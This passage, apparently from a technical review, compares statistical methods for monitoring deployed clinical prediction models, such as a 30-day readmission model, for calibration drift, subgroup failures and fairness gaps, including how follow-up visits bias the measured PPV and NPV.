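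Feng and colleagues list several possible causes of the alarm. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection may have affected patients' health. The chart can't distinguish between these causes. The researchers had accepted a 20% false alarm rate, so the alarm alone is modest evidence of a change, although its timing makes a change plausible.

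Monitoring raised no alarm for a second version of the model, which was retrained after every ten observations. This is not a fair comparison with the locked version, because monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change. The monitoring also had less power because it used only 60% of the data, with the rest used for retraining.

In their simulations, false alarms exceeded the target when the initial data set was small. In the readmission example, 200 patients would include only about 18 who return. Detection also took much longer when clinicians treated nearly everyone with a high predicted risk and the change mainly affected those patients. If the hospital books a visit for everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, the chart has no untreated patients above that threshold and can't detect a change among them.

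### Curves that update with each patient

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system by Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues that alerts technical staff when calibration deteriorates. The system adjusts a calibration curve slightly after each outcome. If the curve puts a patient's risk at 20% and the patient returns, the curve moves up a little around that point. The distance between the curve and the diagonal is a running measure of miscalibration.

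The detector tracks this measure over a window of recent patients, which grows while the errors are stable. If recent errors are clearly larger than older ones, the detector raises an alarm and drops the older patients from the window. In simulations, the remaining patients came mostly from after the drift began, which makes them suitable for updating the model.

By contrast, *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a fixed window of 2,000 COVID-19 patients that moved forward 500 patients at a time. After a sudden change, such a window still includes old data until 2,000 new patients have entered it, so any update before then partly fits the model to conditions that no longer exist.

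In *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis presents the Vanderbilt system's methods as suitable for any model of a yes-or-no outcome. This makes sense because the curve needs only predictions and outcomes, but Franck and colleagues describe the system as limited to logistic regression. The false alarm rate over years of use is a greater concern. Farran points out that ADWIN, which also uses an adaptive window, limits false alarms within each window but not over the whole stream.

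### What an alarm reveals about the error

| Method | Can it detect an error present since launch? | Information available after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE | Yes | Which risk groups had too many or too few events |
| Calibration CUSUM | Yes, if it resembles the chosen error | The chosen error fits recent outcomes better than calibration does |
| PITMonitor | No | An estimated date, and a histogram from which staff can judge the direction |
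| Score-based CUSUM (nausea study) | Only if the expected risks come from the model itself | An approximate date, and the direction of the accumulated differences |
| Dynamic calibration curve | Not if the error stays the same | The current curve, and recent patients for an update |

Different errors can trigger the same calibration CUSUM chart, although this method seems to give the most specific diagnosis. In the earlier example of a slope of 0.5, low-risk patients' actual odds of the outcome are almost twice the predicted odds. A chart set to detect doubled odds will therefore also rise in a hospital where most patients are at low risk. In the photograph study, a single fault set off both the chart for a shift and the chart for overly extreme predictions. Staff therefore need to draw a calibration curve before they decide whether to correct the intercept, correct the slope or refit the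 model.

PITMonitor's estimated date for a change was off by about seven observations on average when the change affected all inputs, but by 1,839 when it was local. The estimate tended to fall at the largest step rather than the first. In a hospital, this could lead staff to look for a cause in a period months after the fault began.

In their basic form, all five methods use only predictions and outcomes, so none can detect errors that cancel out between groups, as in the earlier example of two districts. The hospital can extend the score-based CUSUM by adding recorded characteristics, such as the district, but it has to decide which ones to include.

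## How should subgroups be chosen and tested?

To detect errors that cancel out between groups, a hospital has to decide which groups to check. It can name groups in advance, such as people over 75 or patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Or it can run an algorithm that searches the records for groups of patients whose outcomes differ from the model's predictions.

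Named groups are easy to explain because staff know which patients an alarm concerns. Testing only a few of them also loses little statistical power, but a failure in any other group can go unnoticed. A search covers many more groups, but many of them contain very few patients, as in the earlier simulation with 81 kinds of patient. The algorithm therefore has to pool similar patients, and the hospital has to use part of its data to find a group and the rest to test it. The test must also be stricter when there are more groups, which is why *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) treats such audits as a multiple testing problem.

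### A chart for the gap between insurance groups

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* called for tests of whether performance gaps between groups change over time. KAISEN, which Roy and colleagues tested on synthetic patients, includes a chart for this purpose. The chart compares the share of patients the model flags in each named group, separately for patients with and without the outcome, and tracks the larger of the two gaps.

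The groups in the experiment were patients with commercial insurance and patients with Medicaid or no insurance, who made up about 30% of the total. The program calculates the gap in rolling windows of 1,200 patients and adds it to a CUSUM:

new value = max(0, old value + gap − baseline gap − 0.005)

The baseline gap is the average over the first eight windows, and the control limit is a multiple of the standard deviation in those windows. At six standard deviations, the limit averaged 0.31. If the gap widened by 0.10 and stayed there, the charted value would rise by 0.095 per window and cross that limit after four windows, or 4,800 patients.

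Roy and colleagues ran the chart 48 times, on 16 conditions in three synthetic cohorts each, and introduced a fault at window 20.

| Control limit (multiple of the standard deviation) | Faults detected | Average delay when detected | Average spacing of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows (1,800 patients) | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows (3,000 patients) | 21 windows |
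| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows (3,400 patients) | 52 windows |

A delay of 3,000 patients lasts six weeks at the large hospital described earlier and 60 weeks at the small one. No limit caught the fault every time, even though it progressively lowered scores by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, for disadvantaged patients who had the outcome.

The average spacing of false alarms is misleading because the alarms were concentrated in a few runs. With the middle limit, all 27 came from five runs in one cohort, where they occurred about once every two windows. The other 43 runs had none. Seven of the eight missed faults came from a different cohort, whose noisy baseline had raised the limit. Eight windows are probably too few for a baseline. With a standard deviation of about 0.05 per window, the average of eight windows has a standard error of 0.018, more than three times the allowance of 0.005. If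 the baseline is too low by that much, the chart drifts upwards even though nothing has changed.

Readmission would make the chart even noisier. The synthetic conditions affected 17% to 38% of patients, but at a readmission rate of 9%, a window would include only about 32 readmitted patients from the disadvantaged group. The share of them that the model flags would have a standard error of about 0.09. Roy and colleagues recommend no default limit and advise hospitals to choose an acceptable false alarm rate first, then set the limit using their own data.

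### Why a gap doesn't show who was harmed

Suppose the readmission model flags 60% of commercially insured patients who are later readmitted and 50% of those on Medicaid. If both shares fall by 20 points, the gap stays at 10 points, although the model misses many more patients in each group. If only the commercial share falls, to 50%, the gap closes but nobody is better off. If the commercial share instead rises to 70%, the gap doubles without harming anyone on Medicaid. The pneumonia model described earlier similarly looked fairer because its calibration had worsened among men.

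KAISEN's measure takes the larger of two gaps, so it can also hide a change in the smaller one. If the groups already differ by 10 percentage points in how often the model flags patients who stay well, a new 9-point difference in how often it misses readmissions leaves the measure unchanged. A hospital that charts a gap therefore also needs to chart each group's own rates.

### Learning the groups from the model's errors

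*Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for strong calibration that does not require the hospital to name the groups. The hospital chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and the null hypothesis is that every group's true risk is within that tolerance of its predicted risk. The hospital can also ignore groups below a minimum size.

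In its simplest form, the test splits the patients into two parts. The analyst uses one part to train several models that predict the residual, the outcome minus the predicted risk, from patients' characteristics. A large positive value suggests that the patient belongs to a group whose risk is higher than predicted. The analyst then sorts the patients in the other part from the largest predicted residual to the smallest and adds up

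(outcome − predicted risk − tolerance) × predicted residual

If a residual model has found a group whose risk is underestimated, the sum climbs through that group and then falls. The test statistic is the highest value the sum reaches for any of the residual models. This is a CUSUM that runs through patients in order of suspected error instead of time. A mirror-image version tests for overestimated risk.

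Picking the highest of many points would normally produce false alarms. To prevent this, the analyst simulates outcomes in which every patient's true risk equals the predicted risk plus the tolerance, which is the worst case the null hypothesis allows. The analyst then analyzes each simulated data set the same way as the real one, including picking the highest point, and sets the critical value so that only 5% of these highest points exceed it. With a single split, this keeps the false alarm rate to at most 5% for any number of patients. A more powerful version uses cross-validation, so that every patient is used on both sides of the split. It guarantees this rate only for large samples, although false alarms stayed within the target in simulations with as few as 100 patients.

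The tolerance reduces the test's power. In the earlier example, patients who live alone have a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 30%. If the hospital had named this group in advance, a one-sided test would need about 110 of these patients for 80% power with no tolerance, and about 480 with a tolerance of five points. A search needs more patients, because the residual models first have to find the group. Trying extra residual models adds little to the number of patients needed, because the theoretical bound on power depends on the number of models only through its logarithm.

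In simulations with ten patient characteristics, the test had more power than five alternatives, including the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Tests that sorted patients only by predicted risk did worst. However, the miscalibrated groups contained 30% to 80% of all patients, and roughly half of the patients had the outcome, so these failures were much easier to detect than one affecting a tenth of patients in the readmission example. Random forests worked well as residual models for finding errors in a logistic regression, but poorly for finding errors in another random forest.

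Feng and colleagues also audited a random forest that predicts 30-day unplanned readmission at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. They trained it on 22,000 patients, then tested it on samples of 2,000 to 8,000 with a tolerance of five points. The test detected overestimated risk more often than the alternatives did. The sum rose briefly and then fell, which suggests that only a small group was affected. Apart from predicted risk, the number of contacts patients had had with the hospital helped most to identify this group. The true risks are unknown in real data, so a higher rejection rate is evidence of greater power only if the model really was miscalibrated, which is likely because the test controls false alarms.

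An earlier version of the paper, *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023), reported a clearer result when it audited a model that predicts death within one year. With a tolerance of 2.5 points, its test's rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of any other test. Calibration curves showed that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. But researchers had to work out this description after the test, which guarantees only that it will rarely report such a group when none exists.

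These tests also examine a model at one point in time. A hospital that repeats them has to correct for the repeated testing, and an alarm may reflect a fault present since launch. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, instead propose a test that checks whether performance has fallen between two hospitals or two periods by more than a chosen amount in any group above a chosen size. In their example, a readmission model is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. A 20-point fall in accuracy among a tenth of patients would be enough to produce that difference.

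### Groups that staff can read

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses a decision tree to search for subgroups, which makes the results easier to describe. At each step, the algorithm tests whether the gap between outcomes and predictions varies with any recorded characteristic. If it does, the algorithm splits patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of such variation. The method can also estimate what would have happened without treatment, which matters when clinicians act on the predictions.

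With 1,000 simulated patients and a well-calibrated model, the tree made a false split in 4.8% of runs. It split in 94% of runs when miscalibration was strongest, but when miscalibration was slight, it identified the responsible characteristics in only 6% of runs. Without treatment, about 40% of these patients would have had the event, so a sample of the same size from the readmission example would be much less informative.

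Neher and Wolfson then examined six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using a trial with 30,510 eligible patients. All six had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82 and generally good overall calibration. The tree showed that one model overestimated risk in a group of 5,993 US patients and underestimated it in a group of 5,013 patients outside the US. Most groups took three or more characteristics to describe, so even a readable rule may not mean much to a ward team. The estimated errors are also exploratory, because the algorithm chose the groups for having large errors. A hospital would need new patients to measure their true size.

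An earlier method shows what can go wrong without a significance test. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation to find the worst-performing group while labelling as few cases as possible. The method measures performance in a few groups, fits a statistical model that predicts performance in the others, and uses that model to choose the most informative group to measure next. It found the worst group after measuring about 100 groups in an income prediction task on US census data, and after 50 to 70 on bike rental data.

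Readmission outcomes don't need to be labelled, so the method would save a hospital little labelling work. Some group will also always perform worst, even if only by chance. Suppose a hospital checks 100 separate groups of 50 unflagged patients, and the true readmission rate is 10% in every group. More often than not, at least one group will have an observed rate of 22% or higher.

### When the groups or the records are wrong

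A fault may affect only some members of a named group. If it affects half of them, the average error is half what it would be if the whole group were affected, and the hospital needs about four times as many patients to detect it. If the fault affects only people over 75 who live alone, and they make up a fifth of the over-75s, a chart for everyone over 75 needs about five times as many hospital patients to detect it as a chart for the affected group alone.

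If the group includes none of the affected patients, the chart looks the same as if the model were working well. Roy and colleagues found a similar problem in another part of KAISEN, a test that alters columns standing in for group membership to check whether a disparity comes from the model. The test classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it unrelated columns, it identified none of 48 disparities caused by the model and reported no material disparity in 36 of them.

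Splitting patients more finely leaves some groups too small to measure. In KAISEN, combinations of race and insurance had the largest gap, averaging 0.70. But the smallest combination had about three patients with the outcome, and the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect was 1.02, above the maximum possible gap of 1. Even if the model flags 60% of patients with the outcome in every group, it will flag all or none of three such patients 28% of the time. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* also found its strongest adequately powered result in a broad group, patients with heart diagnoses, while results for that group's smaller intersections were uncertain. A search can pool evidence across similar combinations, but it cannot confirm a failure that affects only three patients with the outcome.

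Unreliable demographic records make real gaps between groups look smaller. Roy and colleagues note that hospitals often lack demographic information or code it poorly. Suppose the model flags 60% of returning patients in one group and 40% in another, and a fifth of the patients recorded in each group really belong to the other. The measured rates are then 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20, and detecting it takes almost three times as many patients. If the hospital later corrects its records, the measured gap grows to 20 points and may set off an alarm even though the model has not changed. Leaving out patients with missing information does not solve the problem, because the model may perform differently for them.

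Comparing AUCs between groups can also make a model look unfair when it isn't. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) defines a group's AUC using only pairs of patients within that group, so the AUC depends on how much risk varies within the group. In the earlier example of a hospital whose patients became more alike, the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.58 although every prediction was right. Two age groups with those mixes of risk would have the same gap in AUC. A hospital can avoid this problem by comparing calibration between groups, or by comparing each group's AUC with its own past values and checking whether the group's mix of risks has changed.

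### Equal calibration or equal error rates?

Error rates also depend on how risk varies within a group. In the next example, every patient has a risk of either 5% or 35%, the model predicts each risk correctly, and the hospital flags everyone above 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 35% risk | 50% | 20% |
| Readmission rate | 20% | 11% |
| Returning patients flagged | 88% | 64% |
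| Other patients flagged | 41% | 15% |
| PPV | 35% | 35% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it misses 12% of returning patients in group A and 36% in group B. A test for equal error rates would eventually raise an alarm, even though the model's predicted risks are all correct.

Neher and Wolfson cite a 2016 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues for the general conflict between such criteria. Bayes' theorem explains it:

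odds of return among flagged patients = odds of return in the group × (share of returning patients flagged / share of other patients flagged)

If the error rates are equal, the last ratio is the same in both groups, so the PPVs must differ whenever the readmission rates do. Calibration does not require equal PPVs, and a calibrated model can have equal error rates at one threshold. But if the error rates were equal at every threshold, each score would have the same likelihood ratio in both groups. The same score would then mean a lower risk in the group with the lower readmission rate, so the model could not be calibrated in both. The only exception is a model that predicts every outcome with certainty.

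The surgical readmission model that Davis and colleagues studied shows a similar pattern. Women were readmitted less often than men. At a common threshold of 8.8%, the model initially flagged a smaller share of women than men, by 14 percentage points among patients who were readmitted and 11 points among those who were not. AUC and calibration did not clearly differ between the sexes, although the estimates for women were imprecise. Davis and colleagues point out that a common threshold makes some gaps inevitable when outcome rates differ.

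A hospital can reduce the gap by using a different threshold for each group. KAISEN first recalibrates the predictions within each group. It then tries 97 thresholds from 0.02 to 0.98 for one group at a time and keeps those that reduce the gap most, as long as overall accuracy stays at least 96% of its original level. On new synthetic patients, this reduced the gap in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. Recalibration alone improved calibration in 33 runs but reduced the gap in only 19, so improving calibration does not reliably reduce the gap.

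If each group has its own threshold, patients with the same risk get different care, and the hospital has to know each patient's group when it makes the decision. In the example above, flagging more of group B's returning patients would mean booking visits for people with a 5% risk. That is 19 unnecessary visits for each useful one, and the hospital had decided to accept no more than four.

Roy and colleagues would prioritize equal missed-case rates for readmission because they consider missed cases the main harm. For deaths in hospital, they prefer calibration because clinicians use the probability itself. But the readmission model's 20% threshold is also a probability, so calibration within groups is the better criterion for readmission too. The gap in missed cases can change for reasons unrelated to the model. If the share of high-risk patients in group B rose from 20% to 50%, the gap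 would disappear without any change in the predictions.

However, calibration within groups is not enough. If the data fault described earlier affected only group B, giving everyone in it the average risk, the model would miss every returning patient in that group while staying calibrated. The hospital could detect this by comparing group B's missed-case rate with the group's rate at launch, without requiring it to match group A's.

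## Which target raises the alarm soonest?

The delays given so far come from simulations with different faults and false alarm rates, so we can't use them to tell which target raises the alarm soonest. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares overall metrics, subgroup metrics and calibration on the same simulated patients. Its case study is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, as in the running example.

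### Three criteria

In their example, the model predicts two risks of return for each patient, one with a follow-up visit and one without. Let a be the option (1 for a visit, 0 for none) and f(x, a) the predicted risk under that option for a patient with characteristics x. Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have under that option, 1 for a return within 30 days and 0 otherwise. The predicted class ŷ(x, a) is 1 if f(x, a) is above the hospital's threshold and 0 otherwise.

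The first criterion sets a minimum for the overall PPV and NPV:

P(Y(a) = v | ŷ(X, a) = v) ≥ c

This is the PPV when v = 1 and the NPV when v = 0. Each has its own minimum c under each option, so the hospital monitors four numbers.

The second criterion requires the same within every named group S, again with separate minimums:

P(Y(a) = v | ŷ(X, a) = v, X in S) ≥ c

The third forbids over-confident predictions for any patient:

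s × (f(x, a) − P(Y(a) = 1 | x)) ≤ δ

Here, s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below. The condition is a one-sided form of strong calibration. With a tolerance δ of two percentage points, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% must have a true risk of at least 78%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% must have a true risk of at most 22%.

Feng and colleagues call the third criterion the strictest, but this is clearly true only if the hospital flags patients at a predicted risk of 50%. At the readmission hospital's threshold of 20%, a flagged patient with a predicted risk of 30% could have a true risk of 5%, which would lower the PPV without violating the criterion. Nearly all of a readmission model's predictions are below 50%, so the criterion mostly tests whether they are too low. If the readmission rate halved, only the few predictions above 50% would violate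 it. The hospital could fix this by making s change sign at 20%. The criterion would then be violated if a flagged patient's prediction was too high or an unflagged patient's was too low.

### How follow-up visits distort PPV and NPV

All three criteria concern what would happen under a given option, but the hospital sees only the outcome of the option each patient received. This can cause bias, as in the earlier example of visits that prevent readmissions. Looking only at patients who had no visit avoids that bias but introduces another, because clinicians don't choose those patients at random.

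Suppose the model flags 100 patients. Without visits, the 50 who are frail would have a 40% risk of returning and the other 50 a 20% risk, so the PPV would be 30%. Clinicians book visits for 40 of the frail patients and 10 of the others. Among the 50 patients without a visit, 4 of the 10 frail patients and 8 of the 40 others return. The PPV in this group is 12/50, or 24%, although nothing is wrong with the model.

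The NPV has the opposite bias. Suppose 200 of 400 unflagged patients have a 15% risk and 200 have a 5% risk, for an NPV of 90%. If clinicians book visits for half of the first group, 25 of the remaining 300 patients return, and the NPV appears to be 91.7%. If everyone's risk then rises by 1.5 percentage points, the true NPV falls to 88.5%, but the records show 90.2%, so a hospital with a minimum of 90% would get no alarm.

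### Weighting the patients who had no visit

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by giving each patient a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that a similar patient receives the same option. Among the flagged patients, the frail ones have a 20% chance of going without a visit, so each frail patient who goes without one gets a weight of 5. The others have an 80% chance and a weight of 1.25. The 10 frail patients now count as 50, with 20 returns, and the 40 others also count as 50, with 10 returns. The weighted PPV is 30/100, which is correct.

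Weighting only works if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option, an assumption called positivity. If clinicians book a visit for every frail patient, p is zero and there are no frail patients left to weight. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that hospitals often assign readmission programmes by a fixed rule, such as a risk score above 10, which makes weighting impossible. The hospital in the running example can't use weighting either if it books a visit for everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more and for nobody else.

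Very small probabilities also make the estimate imprecise. If clinicians booked visits for 49 of the 50 frail patients, the remaining one would have a weight of 50. The PPV estimate from this patient and the 40 others would be about as precise as one from four unweighted patients.

The probabilities must also be right. Suppose clinicians come to trust the model more and book visits for 90% of frail patients, while the hospital still uses a weight of 5. Five frail patients go without a visit and two of them return. Those two count as 10 returns instead of 20, so the chart's estimate of the PPV drops from 30% to 20% although the model is as good as before. In their nausea study, Feng and colleagues point to a sepsis alert system called TREWS, whose users responded differently depending on their earlier experience with it. A hospital that uses weights therefore has to check whether clinicians'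 behaviour is changing.

A hospital can get the probabilities in two ways. It can estimate them from clinicians' decisions during an initial phase, when the model is in use but monitoring hasn't started. This works only if the records contain everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. The hospital can also assign visits at random, with known probabilities that can favour the option the model recommends.

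Randomisation is easier to justify when an error does little harm. In an earlier version of the comparison, *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) used nausea after surgery as their example and suggested that hospitals might accept randomisation because nausea isn't life-threatening. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* raises an ethical objection to a related design, which hides the model's output for randomly chosen patients. Those patients may receive worse care once clinicians rely on the model.

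### A chart that needs no weights

The chart for the third criterion compares each patient's outcome with the model's prediction for the option the patient received:

increment = s × (predicted risk − outcome) − δ

The chart compares each frail patient's outcome with the predicted risk for the care they received, with or without a visit. Clinicians' decisions affect how often the chart checks each prediction, but not whether the prediction is correct. If all predictions are within the tolerance, the chart's increments average zero or less regardless of who gets visits. Controlling false alarms therefore doesn't require positivity or an initial phase.

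It needs enough patients under each option to detect a failure, because it can't reveal errors in predictions that nobody checks. If clinicians choose who gets a visit, their choice must also be unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded characteristics. The method in the nausea study required only that any bias from unrecorded information stay constant, but in simulations the chart's power dropped by 30% when clinicians started to rely more on such information just as the model failed.

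Feng and colleagues tested each criterion with both kinds of data, which gives six procedures:

| Criterion | Visits assigned at random | Clinicians decide on visits |
|---|---|---|
| Overall PPV and NPV | Needs positivity | Needs positivity, complete records of what influences decisions, and an initial phase |
| Subgroup PPV and NPV | Also needs named groups and minimums for each | Also needs named groups and minimums for each |
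| No over-confident risks | Needs named groups and a tolerance | Also needs complete records of what influences decisions |

The third criterion applies to every patient, but its chart adds up increments only within named groups, so the chart can miss errors that cancel out inside a group, as in the two-district example.

The chart statistic in the subgroup procedures is the largest sum for any group. Feng and colleagues divided each group's sum by an estimate of how much its increments vary, so that noisy groups would not dominate. A hospital can also drop a group in which one option is very rare, but it cannot do this with the overall PPV.

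### The simulated comparison

Each simulated patient had two characteristics. The researchers trained a random forest on 5,000 patients and did not update it afterwards. At visits where clinicians made the decision, they nearly always chose the option with the lower predicted risk. The random assignment also favoured that option, but less strongly.

One new patient arrived at each time point. At time 500, the true risks under one of the two options changed by 10 or 20 percentage points. The change affected everyone, a known group with 40% of patients, or a "misspecified" group with 35% that none of the charts tracked, for 12 settings in total. All three criteria tolerated a deviation of two percentage points, so the change violated each of them. Each chart had a false alarm rate of 10% over 4,000 time points, which would be 80 weeks at the small hospital and eight at the large one. The subgroup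 and calibration charts tracked all patients, the known group, and everyone outside it.

Among the procedures that corrected for the effect of visits, those for the third criterion were consistently the most powerful, and their advantage tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients. The ranking of the other two criteria depended on how widespread the change was and whether it stayed within the known group. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a fault in a tenth of patients barely changed the overall PPV, while testing many groups required a stricter significance level.

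Feng and colleagues also ran a chart of the overall PPV and NPV with no correction. It was the fastest chart when the change affected everyone, but one of the slowest in some other settings. Its speed is misleading because the observed PPV had already dropped substantially when the model was deployed, before anything went wrong. A hospital using this chart could get an alarm just because clinicians had started to follow the model.

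Randomly assigning visits sped up detection when the change affected patients who had visits and slowed it when the change affected patients who didn't, because clinicians assigned fewer visits than randomisation did. Randomisation helped the PPV and NPV charts more than the calibration chart because it made their weights less extreme. The calibration chart did about equally well with or without randomisation, so Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice for a hospital that doesn't randomise.

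The paper plots the share of runs with an alarm by each time point but gives no average delays. The curves therefore support a ranking of the criteria, but not an estimate of how many patients a hospital would save by switching.

### How much of the lead would carry over to a hospital?

The simulated change was the kind the third criterion is meant to detect. In the affected group, risks below 50% rose and risks above 50% fell, so the model became over-confident for every patient in it. If all risks had risen by 10 points, predictions below 50% would have raised the third chart and predictions above 50% would have lowered it, so the effects would have offset each other. The NPV chart avoids this problem because it follows only patients with low predicted risks. Most predictions in a readmission model are below 50%, so the third chart for such a model would detect a general rise in risk but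 miss a general fall.

The formula that generated the outcomes also gave visits implausible effects. A visit lowers one patient's risk from 90% to 15% but raises another's from 10% to 94%. With effects this large, clinicians who follow the model almost never choose the option with the higher predicted risk, and the few patients who get it have very large weights. If the model's predictions are right, the first patient gets a visit 98.9% of the time and otherwise has a weight of about 88, compared with 5.4 under random assignment. Real follow-up visits have much smaller effects, so the weights in a hospital might be less extreme, which would reduce the third criterion's advantage. A strict rule for assigning visits would make the weights more extreme and increase that advantage.

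Part of the advantage may also come from how the weighted charts are built. For a patient in class v, the chart's increment is

c − 1/p if the patient received option a and had outcome v

c otherwise

Suppose every unflagged patient has a 5% risk without a visit and the minimum NPV is 0.93. If nobody gets a visit, the NPV chart and the third chart both add 0.93 for each unflagged patient who returns and subtract 0.07 for each one who does not, so neither chart has an advantage.

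Now suppose a random fifth of unflagged patients get a visit. The NPV chart adds 0.93 for each of them, whatever their outcome, and subtracts 0.32 for each patient without a visit who stays out of hospital. The increments are still right on average, but much of their variation now reflects who got a visit. If the risk without a visit rises to 10%, a single test on these increments needs about 2,600 unflagged patients for 80% power. The third chart needs about 800 if it follows only patients without a visit. An NPV chart would also need about 800 if it left out patients with visits and weighted the others by 1.25, but the simulation did not include such a chart.

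The misspecified group was also easier to find than its name suggests. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, about 85% of its members were also in the known group and made up about 60% of that group's patients, so the known group's charts could still detect most of the change. But a real failure could affect a group that barely overlaps with any the hospital has named.

The changes were also large. In a hospital where 9% of patients are readmitted, a rise of 10 percentage points would more than double the readmission rate. A 10-point shift exceeds the tolerance by eight points and a five-point shift exceeds it by three, so detecting the smaller shift takes about seven times as many patients if the outcomes are equally variable.

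The control limits, by contrast, should have favoured the PPV and NPV charts. Feng and colleagues set all the limits by simulating outcomes under the third criterion. Limits based on the weaker criteria would have been higher and slower to trigger an alarm, because they would have had to allow for more kinds of acceptable performance. The third chart was still the most powerful.

An alarm from the third chart may reveal an error present since launch, because a random forest trained on 5,000 patients is unlikely to predict everyone's risk within two points. If the chart was already rising before the change at time 500, it would reach its alarm threshold sooner and seem to detect the change faster. The researchers checked the false alarm rate in separate runs without a change, but a hospital can't do this for its own model because it doesn't know the true risks. They advise that the model may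 need recalibration before monitoring starts.

The comparison used a fixed model, but some hospitals update theirs. In simulations for the nausea study, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations after a large change. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already restored calibration.

Finally, the simulation includes only one of the six sources of bias that Feng and colleagues list for readmission. For example, clinicians might consult the model only for difficult cases, or insurers might change coverage based on predicted risk. A hospital might also be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model had once flagged them. That last bias would affect all three criteria, since it changes the outcome.

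### AUC was not in the comparison

Feng and colleagues describe the AUC as slow to reveal a change, but they did not simulate a chart of it. An AUC chart might even do well on the kind of change they simulated. Suppose half of all patients have a true risk of 20% and half a risk of 80%, the model predicts both correctly, and nobody gets a visit. If the risks then move to 30% and 70%, the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.70. A single test of the AUC needs about 140 patients to detect this with 80% power. The third chart with no tolerance needs the same number, because in this example both depend only on how many patients the model classifies correctly. A test of the PPV alone would need twice as many patients, because only half are flagged.

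This example is unusually favourable to the AUC, which barely changes under many other faults. But it shows that how quickly the AUC detects a failure depends on the type of failure. The simulation provides no evidence on how the AUC would rank against the other criteria.

Follow-up visits bias the AUC as well. For a randomised trial, Chen and colleagues derive how far the AUC among patients with a visit differs from the AUC the model would have if nobody had one. Their result can be written as

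difference = [σ − τ(1 − μ₀ − μ₁)(AUC − 0.5)] / (μ₁(1 − μ₁))

μ₀ and μ₁ are the readmission rates without and with visits, τ is μ₁ − μ₀, and AUC is measured without visits. σ is the covariance between a patient's predicted-risk rank (scaled from 0 to 1) and the effect of a visit on that patient's risk.

In the earlier hospital, where half of patients have a 5% risk and half a 35% risk, visits halve the higher risk and leave the lower one unchanged. The readmission rate falls from 20% to 11.25%, σ is −0.022, and the formula gives a change in AUC of −0.08. Apart from rounding, this matches the earlier fall in AUC from 0.73 to 0.66. AUC falls more when the patients the model ranks highest are those whom visits help most.

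The simplest correction is to calculate the AUC only from patients randomly assigned to no visit, but this discards the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues use the untreated patients to estimate how likely each treated patient would have been to return without a visit, and how much the visit changed that risk. They use these estimates to reweight the treated patients and include them in the AUC. In their experiments, this picked the better of two models more reliably than using untreated patients alone. The method could make an AUC chart more precise in a hospital that already randomises, but they tested it for choosing between models, not for detecting a decline.

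### Estimating the loss instead of testing for it

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* criticises the charts of Feng and colleagues because they signal a change without estimating its size. It proposes a correction for the observed PPV:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the model on the readmission rate / share of patients flagged)

The model's effect is the change in readmissions caused by the extra visits it prompts. Suppose 5% of patients had visits before deployment and 15% do now, and each visit lowers a patient's risk by 10 percentage points. The extra visits then lower the hospital's readmission rate by 0.10 × 0.10, or one percentage point. If the model flags 10% of patients and has an observed PPV of 20%, the corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.01/0.10 = 30%.

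The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how much visits lower risk. If they lower it by five percentage points instead of 10, the PPV is 25%, so an error in the estimated effect could look like a decline in the model or hide a real one. In the paper's simulations, where the effect could be estimated well, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. Without correction, the PPV was off by about 65% of its true value once the model had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points.

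The paper also concludes that treatment does not bias the NPV, whereas Feng and colleagues find that treatment inflates it. They make different assumptions about clinicians and define the NPV differently. The paper assumes that the model influences care only through alerts, so unflagged patients receive the same care as before, and its NPV depends on how many of them would return under that care. Feng and colleagues allow clinicians to respond to the predicted risk itself, and their NPV depends on how many unflagged patients would return if none of them had a visit. In a hospital that displays the risk, a clinician might well book a visit for a patient at 19%, just below the threshold. The NPV would then need correcting under either definition.

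## What can a clinical team make of each alarm?

An alarm helps patients only if someone can work out what it means and what to do next. Feng and colleagues therefore rated how interpretable each criterion in their comparison was, in addition to simulating its speed. They rated overall and subgroup PPV and NPV "high" and the ban on over-confident predictions "medium". These ratings are their own judgement, which they did not test with clinicians or quality teams.

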